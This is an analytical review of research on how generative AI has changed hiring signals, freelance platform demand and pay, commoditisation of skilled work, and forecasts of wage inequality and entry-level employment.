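Employers can judge people more accurately when they have seen more of their work. Suppose a single client's review has a reliability of 0.2. If the errors in different reviews are unrelated, the average of *n* reviews has a reliability of *n* / (*n* + 4), which is 0.2 after one review and 0.8 after sixteen. A translator whose work is worth $30 an hour, in a market where the average is $20, would earn $20 with no reviews, $22 after one and $28 after sixteen. A newcomer whose work is worth less than $20 would at first earn more than it is worth, because clients can't yet judge it accurately.

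A tailored letter was one of the few ways for a skilled newcomer to stand out. In *Making Talk Cheap*, 71 per cent of the workers who applied before ChatGPT had no previous jobs on the platform. The researchers estimate that more than a quarter of workers would, in effect, have paid to be hired, probably because a first job brings reviews that help them get the next one. When employers give less weight to letters and more to reputation, workers with a record gain an advantage over equally skilled newcomers. That advantage can also protect mediocre workers who have been on the platform for years.

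AI interviews seem to do the opposite. Aka and colleagues analysed 4,372 past candidates who had taken both an AI interview and a final human one. They trained two models to predict who would pass. One used conventional information about the candidates and jobs, and the other also used the AI interview report. The table shows how often each model would correctly rank a randomly chosen candidate who passed above one who failed. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

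| Candidates | Without the AI interview | With the AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 62% | 79% |
| More senior | 78% | 86% |

The difference in accuracy between junior and more senior candidates falls from 16 percentage points to 7. Skilled juniors with unimpressive résumés stand to gain the most, and weak juniors with impressive ones to lose the most. These figures cover only people who completed both interviews, so they don't show how accurate the system would be for those who dropped out.

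AI interviews could also lose their value in the same way as letters if applicants can easily get another AI to answer for them. The micro1 platform gives each interview a proctoring score to check for cheating. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first 10 per cent of a job before offering the rest. A short trial is harder to fake and could give a newcomer a first review, although it costs the employer more than reading a letter.

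The field evidence suggests that AI leaves employers knowing less about applicants when they choose from written applications, and more when they add AI interviews for entry-level jobs. The loss of information mainly hurts skilled workers without a track record. The best evidence for this loss comes from two studies of the same freelance platform, so it may be smaller where employers have always interviewed people before hiring them. AI interviews help capable applicants whom employers would otherwise have overlooked, but this benefit is much less certain for experienced professionals, who have more to show on their résumés and may refuse the interview. Zhang's simulated platform, where AI makes skill easier to see, therefore describes AI-assisted hiring for junior jobs better than it describes a freelance market that relies on written proposals.

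## Freelance markets since ChatGPT

A skilled worker's pay depends both on what employers can learn from an application and on how much they will pay for skill. Freelance platforms are useful for studying the second because they resemble the competitive markets of economic theory. On Upwork, one of the largest, clients can compare many workers' hourly rates, qualifications and reviews before hiring, and most contracts are short, so clients can soon choose again. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article by researchers who have studied Upwork, contrasts this with ordinary employment, where contracts adjust slowly and a job usually combines tasks that AI can do with others that it can't. The effects of AI should therefore appear sooner on a freelance platform, but they may also be larger than in an ordinary firm.

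### Which work lost demand

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) reports that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding on a large platform fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. Posts for image work fell by 17 per cent after AI image generators appeared.

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) divided more than 3 million job posts from 2021 to 2023 into 116 kinds of work. They classed work as substitutable if a non-expert with a chatbot could do it about as well as an expert, and as complementary if it still needed an expert but a chatbot could at least halve the time it took. They treated everything else as unaffected.

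After ChatGPT's release, posts for substitutable work fell by 24 per cent relative to unaffected work. Posts for unaffected work were growing, so the absolute fall was only about 11 per cent. (The paper reports 7 per cent, but it adds two percentages that it should have compounded.) The losses were mainly in jobs expected to last three weeks or less. Demand for "about us" pages fell by 59 per cent, and demand for translation between Western European languages fell by 23 per cent. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

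Clients also stated how experienced a freelancer they wanted. For substitutable work, posts fell by 17 per cent for novices, 24 per cent for intermediate workers and 26 per cent for veterans, though the differences between these groups could be due to chance. For complementary work, which includes much of web development, posts for novices fell by 15 per cent while demand for the other two groups barely changed. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that clients' own junior staff could now do more with AI, so companies needed fewer novices from outside. Experienced freelancers may also have been using AI for the simple parts of a project.

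### How skilled workers become interchangeable

Suppose one copywriter's text is worth $300 to a client and another's is worth $200. If many writers like the second charge $150, the better writer can charge up to $100 more, or $250. AI then raises the value of the better text to $310 and the weaker one to $280. If the weaker writers still charge $150, the better writer can now charge only $30 more, or $180, even though the better text has improved too. Clients have less reason to care whom they hire, so price matters more in their choice.

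Economists call this the commoditisation of labour. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, develop a formal theory of it, although their examples are fast-food kitchens, warehouses and scripted call centres rather than generative AI. In their model, a company standardises a share *s* of the tasks in a job, so that anyone can do them equally well. The job's output is

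*A* = *z*^*s* × *ω*^(1 − *s*),

where *z* is the quality of the company's technology and *ω* is how good the worker is at the job. If *s* is 0.5, a worker who is twice as good produces 41 per cent more. If *s* rises to 0.63, the advantage shrinks to 29 per cent. According to Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, an increase of this size at the largest firms reduces their wage premium over small firms from 50 to 30 per cent in the model, while their output per worker rises by more than 25 per cent.

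Pay falls in the model because a company that can fill a vacancy with almost anyone loses little when a worker leaves. This differs from automation, since every task still needs a person. The fall in pay also requires employers to have some power over wages, which they have in the model because hiring takes time and jobs are costly to create. Clients who compete with many others for freelancers should have less of that power. But the extra pay that better copywriters earn can shrink even without it, so freelance data can be used to test whether workers are becoming more interchangeable, but not the whole theory.

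### Skill and price on Upwork

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) looks for this change in the records of 49,610 Upwork workers who started at least one contract in 2022. These workers completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

For each quarter, the researchers built a statistical model to predict how many contracts each worker would get, using four kinds of information:

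- **Self-presentation:** the worker's title, description and skill tags.
- **Credentials:** education, previous jobs and portfolio.
- **Reputation:** reviews, badges and earlier contracts on the platform.
- **Price:** the posted hourly rate.

Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to turn the text into numbers. To measure how much credentials, for example, contributed to the prediction for a worker, they added credentials to every possible combination of the other three and averaged the changes in the prediction. This average is called a Shapley value. They then compared how the contributions changed after ChatGPT in job categories with different AI exposure. The table shows the estimated difference between translation, which is the most exposed category, and a category with no exposure.

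| Outcome | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for workers | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Contribution of credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Contribution of reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three together | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Demand gap between workers with strong and weak profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
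| Demand gap between expensive and cheap workers | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

The 7.8 per cent figure means that information about skill and experience predicted 7.8 per cent less demand for workers in the most exposed category, relative to an unexposed one. It doesn't mean that clients gave skill and experience 7.8 per cent less weight. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so when demand fell in exposed categories, at least some of them had to fall too. A profile also indicates what kind of work someone does, so if clients needed fewer translators, the contribution of translators' profiles could fall even if clients still chose among translators exactly as before.

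Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total fall is partly mechanical, but stress that the contribution of price rose despite it. They also tested commoditisation more directly by comparing workers whose profiles predicted high demand before ChatGPT with those whose profiles predicted low demand. The gap between the two halves narrowed more in exposed categories.

Some of that narrowing may come from measuring demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. If one worker averages four contracts a quarter, another averages one, and each loses a tenth of their contracts, the measure falls by 0.083 for the first and 0.051 for the second. The measured gap shrinks by 0.032, about half of the estimated 0.064, although the first worker still gets four times as many contracts as the second.

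The shift towards cheaper workers is probably less vulnerable to this problem, because a worker's rate was only weakly related to the strength of their profile. The shift is also what commoditisation predicts, whereas demand should have moved towards expensive workers if clients had started to treat a high rate as a sign of quality. But it is statistically significant only in the last four quarters. When the researchers randomly reassigned exposure scores among job categories, 12 per cent of the reassignments produced a shift at least that large, and 0.5 per cent produced both a shift and a narrowing between strong and weak profiles as large as the real ones. The evidence for commoditisation is therefore suggestive, and stronger for the last four quarters than for the whole period.

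Another weakness of the data is that Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026. A translator who cut their rate from $60 to $30 after ChatGPT would appear to have charged $30 all along, so their success in getting work could look like a shift towards cheap workers. This is probably not a large problem, since workers' rates in 2026 correlated at 0.85 with their hourly earnings before ChatGPT.

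A more worrying problem is that the data exclude anyone who closed their account before March 2026, and these people may have been hit hardest. If most of them had weak profiles, the study understates the losses at the bottom and overstates how much the gap narrowed. The exposure scores also cover only text-based AI, so they treat graphic design as completely unexposed. Some of the supposedly unaffected workers had lost work to image generators, which probably makes the estimated effects too small.

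On Freelancer.com, tailored letters lost value once AI could write them. The Upwork results suggest that clients may also be giving less weight to things AI can't easily fake, such as a degree or a long record of good reviews. If so, clients may value skill itself less, as well as finding it harder to recognise.

### Did the best freelancers lose most?

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers until April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less than freelancers in less affected occupations. The results for designers and artists after the release of image generators were almost identical. The 2 per cent figure is hard to compare with the much larger falls in job posts because it comes from a transformed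 measure, which is hard to read as a percentage when most freelancers get no new job in most months. The chance of getting at least one job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth of its usual level.

Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past jobs, past earnings, success rate, hourly rate and other signs of quality, and found that the stronger ones were generally no better protected from these losses. Those with higher past earnings lost more work. The researchers call the evidence of larger losses at the top "suggestive", though the later Brookings article states the result more firmly. That caution seems right, because many of the differences weren't statistically significant. Freelancers who rarely had work also had little to lose, which can make the losses of busy freelancers look disproportionate.

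Commoditisation could explain why top freelancers lost more, but there are other possible explanations. The best freelancers may have specialised in jobs that AI happened to do well, or weaker freelancers may have been quicker to use AI. Top freelancers also charged more and didn't cut their prices significantly, so clients who cared about cost had a reason to go elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that less skilled freelancers have fared worse. Teutloff and colleagues found falling demand for novices in complementary work. They also cite a study of an online design platform where less capable designers left after AI image generators arrived, while more capable ones moved to complex projects. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs in exposed fields were more complex and better paid. Stephany argued in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (2026) that freelancers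 with commodified skills were struggling, while those with complex expertise were adapting, partly by using AI themselves.

These findings can be compatible because they compare different groups of workers. An excellent proofreader may lose their advantage over an average one if AI makes both their work nearly perfect, while a specialist who edits medical research may still gain work relative to both. A strong record therefore seems to offer less protection than doing work that AI can't yet do well, and some skilled freelancers will find it easier than others to move into such work.

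### A creative market without a middle

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, January 2026) simulates what might happen if AI took over the cheaper end of a creative market. Each creator can work by hand or use AI. Working by hand costs more as quality rises, while AI is cheap but can't exceed a fixed quality. In the main version, AI costs 5 per cent as much as a human and reaches 65 per cent of human creative quality.

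Because AI's quality is limited, it removes the middle of the market, where human work is only slightly better than AI's. In a made-up example, AI illustrations have a quality of 6.5 and sell for $1. Buyers will pay $4 more for each extra point of quality, and an illustrator needs at least $8 to cover the time an illustration takes. An illustrator who works at quality 10 can charge $15, but one who works at quality 7 can charge only $3, which doesn't cover their time. Nobody sells hand-made work of a quality below 8.25, because buyers would pay less than $8 for it.

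In the theory, the creators in the middle switch to AI rather than leave the market. They then all produce work of the same quality and earn the same, so being more skilled no longer earns them more. Zhang and Zhang also say that the least skilled creators leave. This doesn't follow from their assumptions, because the profit from using AI doesn't depend on skill. If using AI is worthwhile for a creator in the middle, it should be worthwhile for the least skilled one too.

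In the paper's simulation, the price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00 units, and AI work sells for 1.10. The share of consumers who buy human work falls from 14.4 to 12.8 per cent, while another 35.4 per cent buy AI work. Most of the AI buyers previously bought nothing. The paper reports a 72.3 per cent fall in the average price, but its figures imply a fall of about 42 per cent.

A separate simulation runs for 200 periods with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The human creators' incomes fall faster than they can learn new skills, and almost all of them leave the market between periods 40 and 60. Their number later recovers to about 18 per cent of the original. Their average technical skill falls by 0.120 and their average creative skill rises by 0.148, as those who remain move away from the work that AI does best.

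That recovery depends heavily on the assumptions. Zhang and Zhang assume that AI's creative ability improves only about a fifth as fast as its technical ability, or a tenth as fast in the final version, so it is not surprising that creativity saves the survivors. The 18 per cent isn't a forecast, because they searched for parameter values at which some humans would survive, and with only 50 creators it amounts to nine people. If AI's quality rose from 6.5 to 9 in the illustration example, even the illustrator working at quality 10 could charge only $5 and would have to stop.

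Intermediate freelancers didn't fare distinctly worse than others in the first year after ChatGPT. In work that AI could substitute for, demand for them fell about as much as demand for highly experienced freelancers. However, the experience level clients request is a crude measure of a freelancer's quality, and the chatbots of 2023 were much weaker than today's.

### Gains at the bottom or losses at the top

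Suppose one translator earns $20,000 a year and another earns $60,000. If AI raises the lower earner's income to $30,000, the ratio between their earnings falls from three to two. The ratio also falls to two if AI reduces the higher earner's income to $40,000. A study that reports only the ratio can't distinguish between these outcomes, but the two translators together earn $90,000 in the first case and $60,000 in the second.

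On Upwork, the gap between freelancers with stronger and weaker profiles seems to have narrowed because the stronger group lost more work. If workers with strong and weak profiles are equally common in exposed categories, Siddiq and Zhang's estimates imply that demand fell by roughly 10 per cent for the stronger half and 4 per cent for the weaker half, relative to similar workers in unexposed categories. In the last four quarters, the falls were about 14 and 4 per cent. In the task experiments, by contrast, the gap narrowed mostly because weaker workers improved.

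Freelancers who get fewer contracts aren't necessarily worse off. A writer who uses AI to finish each job in half the time may be happy with slightly fewer jobs. This depends on how much time AI saves them and how much of the benefit they keep.

### Who keeps the saving

Suppose AI cuts the time a translator needs for a $200 job from ten hours to five. If the price stays at $200, the translator's earnings rise from $20 to $40 an hour. If rivals with the same tool bid the price down to $100, the client keeps the whole saving, and the translator still earns $20 an hour but needs twice as many jobs to earn the same income. If the client uses AI directly, the translator gets nothing, and the client and the AI company share the saving.

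Who benefits from faster work also depends on the type of contract. About 39 per cent of contracts in Siddiq and Zhang's data are hourly. On these, if the rate stays the same, the client pays less as soon as the freelancer works faster. On a fixed-price contract, the freelancer keeps the benefit until clients or rivals push the price down.

Early data don't clearly show whether clients paid less per job. Teutloff and colleagues estimated that budgets for substitutable work fell by about 12 per cent, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the true figure could be anywhere from a fall of 23 per cent to a rise of 1 per cent. Demirci and colleagues found that budgets for exposed jobs rose by 5.7 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. That average could have risen without any job paying more. If a market has two $50 jobs and one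 $200 job, and one of the $50 jobs disappears, the average rises from $100 to $125.

Freelancers also faced more rivals for each remaining job, with applications per post rising by about 9 per cent in Demirci and colleagues' data and 22 per cent in Teutloff and colleagues'. Platform rules can make rivals compete harder on price. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance platform whose workers were AI agents. When the platform published previous winning prices, the agents undercut one another and spent less time training. People may not respond the same way, but the paper cites evidence that open bidding also lowers pay on platforms with human workers.

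The best evidence on savings comes from firms that stopped hiring freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) analysed payments by companies that use Ramp, an expense-management service, and had hired through freelance platforms in early 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelance platforms' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent. More than half of the companies that had used such platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them in the same quarter of 2025.

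The companies most reliant on freelancers spent about 3 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The next most reliant group spent 30 cents more. Taken at face value, these figures mean that companies saved between 70 and 97 cents of every dollar they stopped paying freelancers.

The true saving is probably smaller. Stevens couldn't see the cost of staff who now do the work with AI or of engineers who maintain the systems, and also left out AI from Google and Microsoft. Some companies may have cut freelance spending for other reasons, and the group most reliant on freelancers had reduced that spending before ChatGPT. Stevens works for Ramp, though it isn't obvious that either a high or a low estimate would benefit the company.

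Buyers don't necessarily get the whole benefit when AI replaces human work. In Zhang and Zhang's simulated creative market, total welfare rises by 0.688 units, of which buyers get 0.426, or about 62 per cent. Sellers get the rest, but human sellers as a group don't benefit, and their sales revenue falls by 23 per cent. AI work sells for 1.10 and costs only 0.05 to produce, although the paper describes the price as close to the cost of production. If AI sellers competed harder, more of the saving would go to buyers, and human creators would have to compete with an even lower price.

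## Wages and jobs across the economy

Even if AI makes accountants and illustrators each 20 per cent more productive, their pay can move in opposite directions. Cheaper illustrations may attract many new buyers, but a company needs only one set of annual accounts, so the price of accounting may fall much further. AI may also let people without years of training do accounts, or it may do part of the job itself. And the owners of accounting firms, or the companies that supply the AI, may keep much of the saving.

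How far the price falls depends on how readily buyers switch to work that has become cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between occupations, *σ*. In the standard formula, an occupation's relative pay is proportional to

*A*^(1 − 1/*σ*) × *L*^(−1/*σ*),

where *A* is its productivity and *L* its number of workers, both relative to other occupations. If *σ* is 2, a 20 per cent gain in productivity raises relative pay by about 10 per cent. If *σ* is 1, the fall in price cancels the gain exactly, and if it is lower still, workers end up earning less than before. An influx of workers lowers pay whatever the value of *σ*.

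*Who Adopts Matters*, a preprint, applies this reasoning to survey data on AI use. Skilled and less-skilled users save almost the same share of their working hours (4.5 and 4.3 per cent), but 41.9 per cent of the skilled group use AI, against 22.9 per cent of the less-skilled group. The skilled group's output therefore rises by about 0.9 per cent relative to the other group's. With *σ* at 1.4, this lowers the relative price of skilled work by 0.65 per cent, an effect described in the preprint as wage compression. But if employers pay for output, the skilled group's relative earnings still rise by about a quarter of 1 per cent.

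### Automating the easy tasks or the expert ones

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but the two occupations then changed in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson give the figures in *Expertise* (2025), with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
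| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks mostly lost their easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as computing prices and compiling inventories. They were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do.

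Autor and Thompson assume that people who can do a difficult task can also do an easier one, but not the reverse, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't. Under these assumptions, automating the expert tasks opens the job to less-trained people, which raises employment and lowers wages. Automating the easy tasks leaves work that demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages rise.

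To test this, the study compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and measured expertise by how specialised the wording was. Across 303 occupations, pay tended to fall and employment to rise where expert tasks had disappeared, while pay tended to rise and employment to fall where easy tasks had disappeared. The number of tasks had a separate effect, as occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

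The theory may not fully explain why employment fell and average pay rose among accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment could also have fallen because companies need only so much bookkeeping. Average pay may have risen just because clerks who could do only simple bookkeeping lost their jobs.

The same distinction matters for generative AI. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) compares university teaching assistants with aerospace engineers, who have similar shares of tasks that AI could automate. The assistants' automatable tasks include some of their more expert ones, such as grading and preparing course material, while the engineers' are mostly documentation and record-keeping. The paper estimates that AI would increase the share of the workforce able to work as teaching assistants by almost 30 percentage points, but would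 hardly change the share able to work as aerospace engineers. A single figure for AI exposure would treat the two occupations as equally affected.

### A forecast in which low earners gain most

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models the whole US labour market. In the model, AI can do a task itself (automation), make everyone faster at it (augmentation) or lower the skill it requires (simplification). Workers choose their occupations, can switch when wages change, and learn from tasks that challenge them.

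The model combines a US government database of 19,530 job tasks with a survey that has followed Americans since 1979, recording their jobs, wages and early test scores. These data show how much people's manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills affect their pay in different jobs. Language models estimated what AI can do for every task in scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers 25 per cent of their time on average and can automate 22 per cent of tasks. It most often lowers a task's skill requirement by one step on a seven-step scale.

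In the model, simplification helps less-skilled workers most because each further step by which a worker falls short of a task's requirement reduces output by a larger percentage. A worker whose skill is *d* steps below the requirement produces exp(−0.044*d*²) times as much as an otherwise similar worker with no shortfall. Being one step short therefore reduces output by about 4 per cent, and being three steps short reduces it by 33 per cent. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, output rises by 25 per cent for a worker who was three steps short and by 4.5 per cent for one who was one step short, but does not change for a worker who already met the requirement.

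In the moderate scenario, average wages eventually rise by 28 per cent, and the 90–10 ratio (the 90th-percentile wage divided by the 10th-percentile wage) falls by 24 per cent. The ratio falls by 13 per cent with slow progress and by 33 per cent with rapid progress. Workers near the bottom of the wage distribution gain most, and those at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing.

Augmentation and automation account for the rise in average wages. Simplification lowers the average by about 3 per cent, because people learn less from easier tasks, but without it inequality would rise slightly instead of falling. The forecast that low-skilled workers gain most therefore depends on AI making many tasks much easier for people who lack the skills, and on employers letting those people do them.

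Some evidence supports the first condition. Weaker workers gained most in many of the task experiments, and the expertise listed in job advertisements has fallen since 2022 in the occupations where the model predicts more simplification. But employers may have started using AI to write the advertisements, which could change the wording without changing the job.

The second condition is harder to meet if low-skilled workers don't get the tools. When Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adopting AI, from 22 per cent of output for the workers who learn most quickly to 28 per cent for the slowest, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 per cent, but the average wage gain shrinks from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Because average wages barely rise, much of the remaining narrowing probably comes from better-paid workers earning less. The researchers expect adoption costs to fall over time, so this version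 is deliberately conservative.

In the model, AI also changes who counts as skilled. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills hold up better. Cleaners and maintenance workers get the largest increase in average pay of any broad occupational group. AI does little of their work, but it lets some of them move into other jobs, and those who stay earn more because they are scarcer.

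RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* describes a separate model by Carpena and Galle (2026) in which workers' moves have a similar effect. Real income rises by 8.7 per cent overall and by about 9.3 per cent for people who didn't finish high school. The gains are more unequal if changing occupation is difficult. That seems a real danger, since a 55-year-old clerk can't become a mechanic as easily as a 20-year-old can.

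### A forecast in which the gap widens

Hosseini and Lichtinger reach the opposite conclusion, even though their model also lets AI open occupations to less expert workers. They estimate that AI saves more time in occupations that require more expertise. This doesn't contradict the experiments, which compared people doing the same task, not people in different occupations, such as lawyers and shop assistants.

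Easier entry into jobs puts downward pressure on pay, but has little effect at the very top. If AI makes a moderately difficult job easier, many people who were just short of qualifying can apply. Making an extremely difficult job slightly easier admits few newcomers, because hardly anyone was close to qualifying. Professionals at the very top therefore get large productivity gains and little new competition, while those in the upper middle get large gains but also face more competition.

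The table shows how wages change at three points in the distribution. The percentages are conversions of the paper's logarithmic figures.

| What AI changes | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirements only | +11% | +8% | +1% |
| Productivity only | +6% | +14% | +29% |
| Both | +21% | +25% | +32% |

When Hosseini and Lichtinger include both effects, the 90–10 ratio rises by about 9 per cent, whereas in Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario it falls by 24 per cent. One reason for the difference is that Hosseini and Lichtinger compare only the average wages of occupations. They leave out any narrowing of pay within an occupation, such as between the best and worst paid paralegals, which is where the equalizing effect appeared in the experiments.

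Another likely reason is that the papers use different elasticities of substitution (*σ*). Althoff and Reichardt set *σ* at 1.57, midway between two earlier estimates, while Hosseini and Lichtinger use 5, which they describe as a standard value. Suppose AI raises productivity in an occupation by 20 per cent and also brings in 20 per cent more workers. With *σ* at 1.57, the productivity gain raises relative pay by 7 per cent and the extra workers lower it by 11 per cent, for a net loss of 5 per cent. With *σ* at 5, the productivity gain raises relative pay by 16 per cent and the extra workers lower it by 4 per cent, for a net gain of 12 per cent. A higher *σ* therefore strengthens the productivity effect, which widens pay gaps, and weakens the effect of extra workers, which narrows them.

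The lower value has more direct evidence behind it, but a higher one may suit Hosseini and Lichtinger's narrower occupations, since buyers can replace a bookkeeper with an accountant more easily than they can replace office work with construction. Running each model with the other's value would show how much of the difference in their results comes from this choice.

Inequality may also take years to narrow. In a second version of their model, Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that people retrain gradually, and they isolate the effect of easier entry. Inequality between occupations then falls by about 9 per cent in the long run, but the first fifth of that fall takes more than nine years.

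### Fewer openings for young workers

Althoff and Reichardt's model has no unemployment, so it can't show what happens to people who fail to get a first job. The most closely watched evidence on this comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

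They find no widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

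The 19 per cent fall is relative to less exposed jobs, and growth in those jobs accounts for almost half of it. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 per cent. These workers are "low-skilled" only in that they lack experience.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and base pay has barely changed. The fall in hiring could explain how AI can help novices in experiments and still harm them in the labour market. The novices in the customer-support study already had jobs, but an employer whose existing staff get more done may not need to hire another person.

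The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. In occupations where they use it more to assist their work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for remote work and rising interest rates.

In the sample of firms observed since 2018, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for graduates, or AI itself may have, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the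 AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the findings, the researchers say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

### Adopting firms and other countries

Comparing firms that adopt generative AI with those that don't gives more direct evidence of its effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. They counted about 10,400 firms as adopters because these had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, by about 9 per cent after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. The junior decline was again mainly due to slower hiring.

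They also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and found roughly the same 9 per cent. A bad quarter or a fall in sales should affect both groups, so this comparison removes much of its influence. But it can't rule out a change that hurts juniors in particular and coincides with adoption, such as a decision to move junior work abroad.

These firms' job advertisements also provide a test of simplification. Tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs, but senior tasks did not measurably move into junior jobs. Althoff and Reichardt's forecast depends on juniors gaining access to more advanced work. So far, juniors at these firms seem to be losing their old work without gaining that access.

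The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release, probably before many firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If AI takes over fewer of those jobs than employers expected, some of the hiring could return.

Even a perfect comparison between firms that adopt generative AI and firms that don't wouldn't measure the effect on total employment. If adopters hire nine fewer graduates and other firms hire those nine instead, the hiring gap between the two groups grows but total employment stays the same.

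*Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about comparisons based on exposure. In its data, advertisements for junior jobs in exposed occupations also fell more than those for senior jobs. But the gap opened in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and its trend didn't change when ChatGPT came out. Differences in how suitable the jobs were for remote work explain the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result survives an adjustment for remote work, so the two studies disagree about more than interpretation.

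Results from other countries are mixed. In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. It found no effect on earnings or hours for workers or workplaces, and ruled out changes larger than 2 per cent two years after the chatbots' launch. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a summary of the research, adds that this holds for early-career jobs, occupations with flexible pay and even workers who reported large benefits from AI.

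This design measures actual use rather than estimates of what AI could do. But if chatbots change wages or hiring at every workplace, including those that don't use them, comparing users with non-users will miss the change. Two years is also a short time, and the American gap has widened since then.

In Sweden, employers with high AI exposure have hired fewer people aged 22 to 25, according to ProMarket. The change in layoffs and resignations was about a quarter as large, perhaps because Swedish rules make it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss workers. In many developed countries, the share of new hires going to people early in their careers has fallen sharply since 2022.

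The slowdown in hiring young people is fairly well established, but it is less clear how much of it AI caused. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison within firms is the best evidence that AI has contributed. But a hiring slowdown tends to hurt young people most whatever its cause, because more of them are looking for a first job.

### Has the skill premium shrunk in Beijing?

If AI makes expert work less scarce, the extra pay for education should fall. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for this fall in almost 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. It measures how exposed each neighbourhood's jobs were to AI in 2018, then compares advertised wages before and after ChatGPT's release.

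Wages fell by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed neighbourhoods in 2023–24 for each standard deviation of exposure. The estimate changed little when the researchers allowed for the government's crackdown on technology companies, the recovery from Covid and the property slump. The effect was largest in 2023 and no longer statistically significant in 2024. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods had peaked in 2021, which suggests something else was already lowering them.

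He and colleagues argue that employers now pay less for skills that AI can reproduce, and that too many educated workers are competing for the remaining jobs. They call this a "high-skill trap". But the evidence for a shrinking skill premium is weaker than the evidence for falling wages in exposed neighbourhoods. In the test that compares changes before and after ChatGPT, the difference between education levels could be due to chance (*p* = 0.178).

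A simpler correlation between exposure, education and wages is highly statistically significant, but its size is hard to believe because it implies that, at average exposure, advertised wages more than triple with each standard deviation increase in education. Job advertisements also show what employers offer new recruits rather than what existing staff earn, so the average advertised wage can fall just because firms advertise more junior jobs.

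### What the owners keep

Wage data don't include profits, so pay can become more equal while income becomes less equal. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, for example, workers receive all the revenue before AI. If AI takes over 22 per cent of an occupation's work, the average in their moderate scenario, and does it 27 per cent more cheaply, their formula implies that workers' share falls to about 80 per cent.

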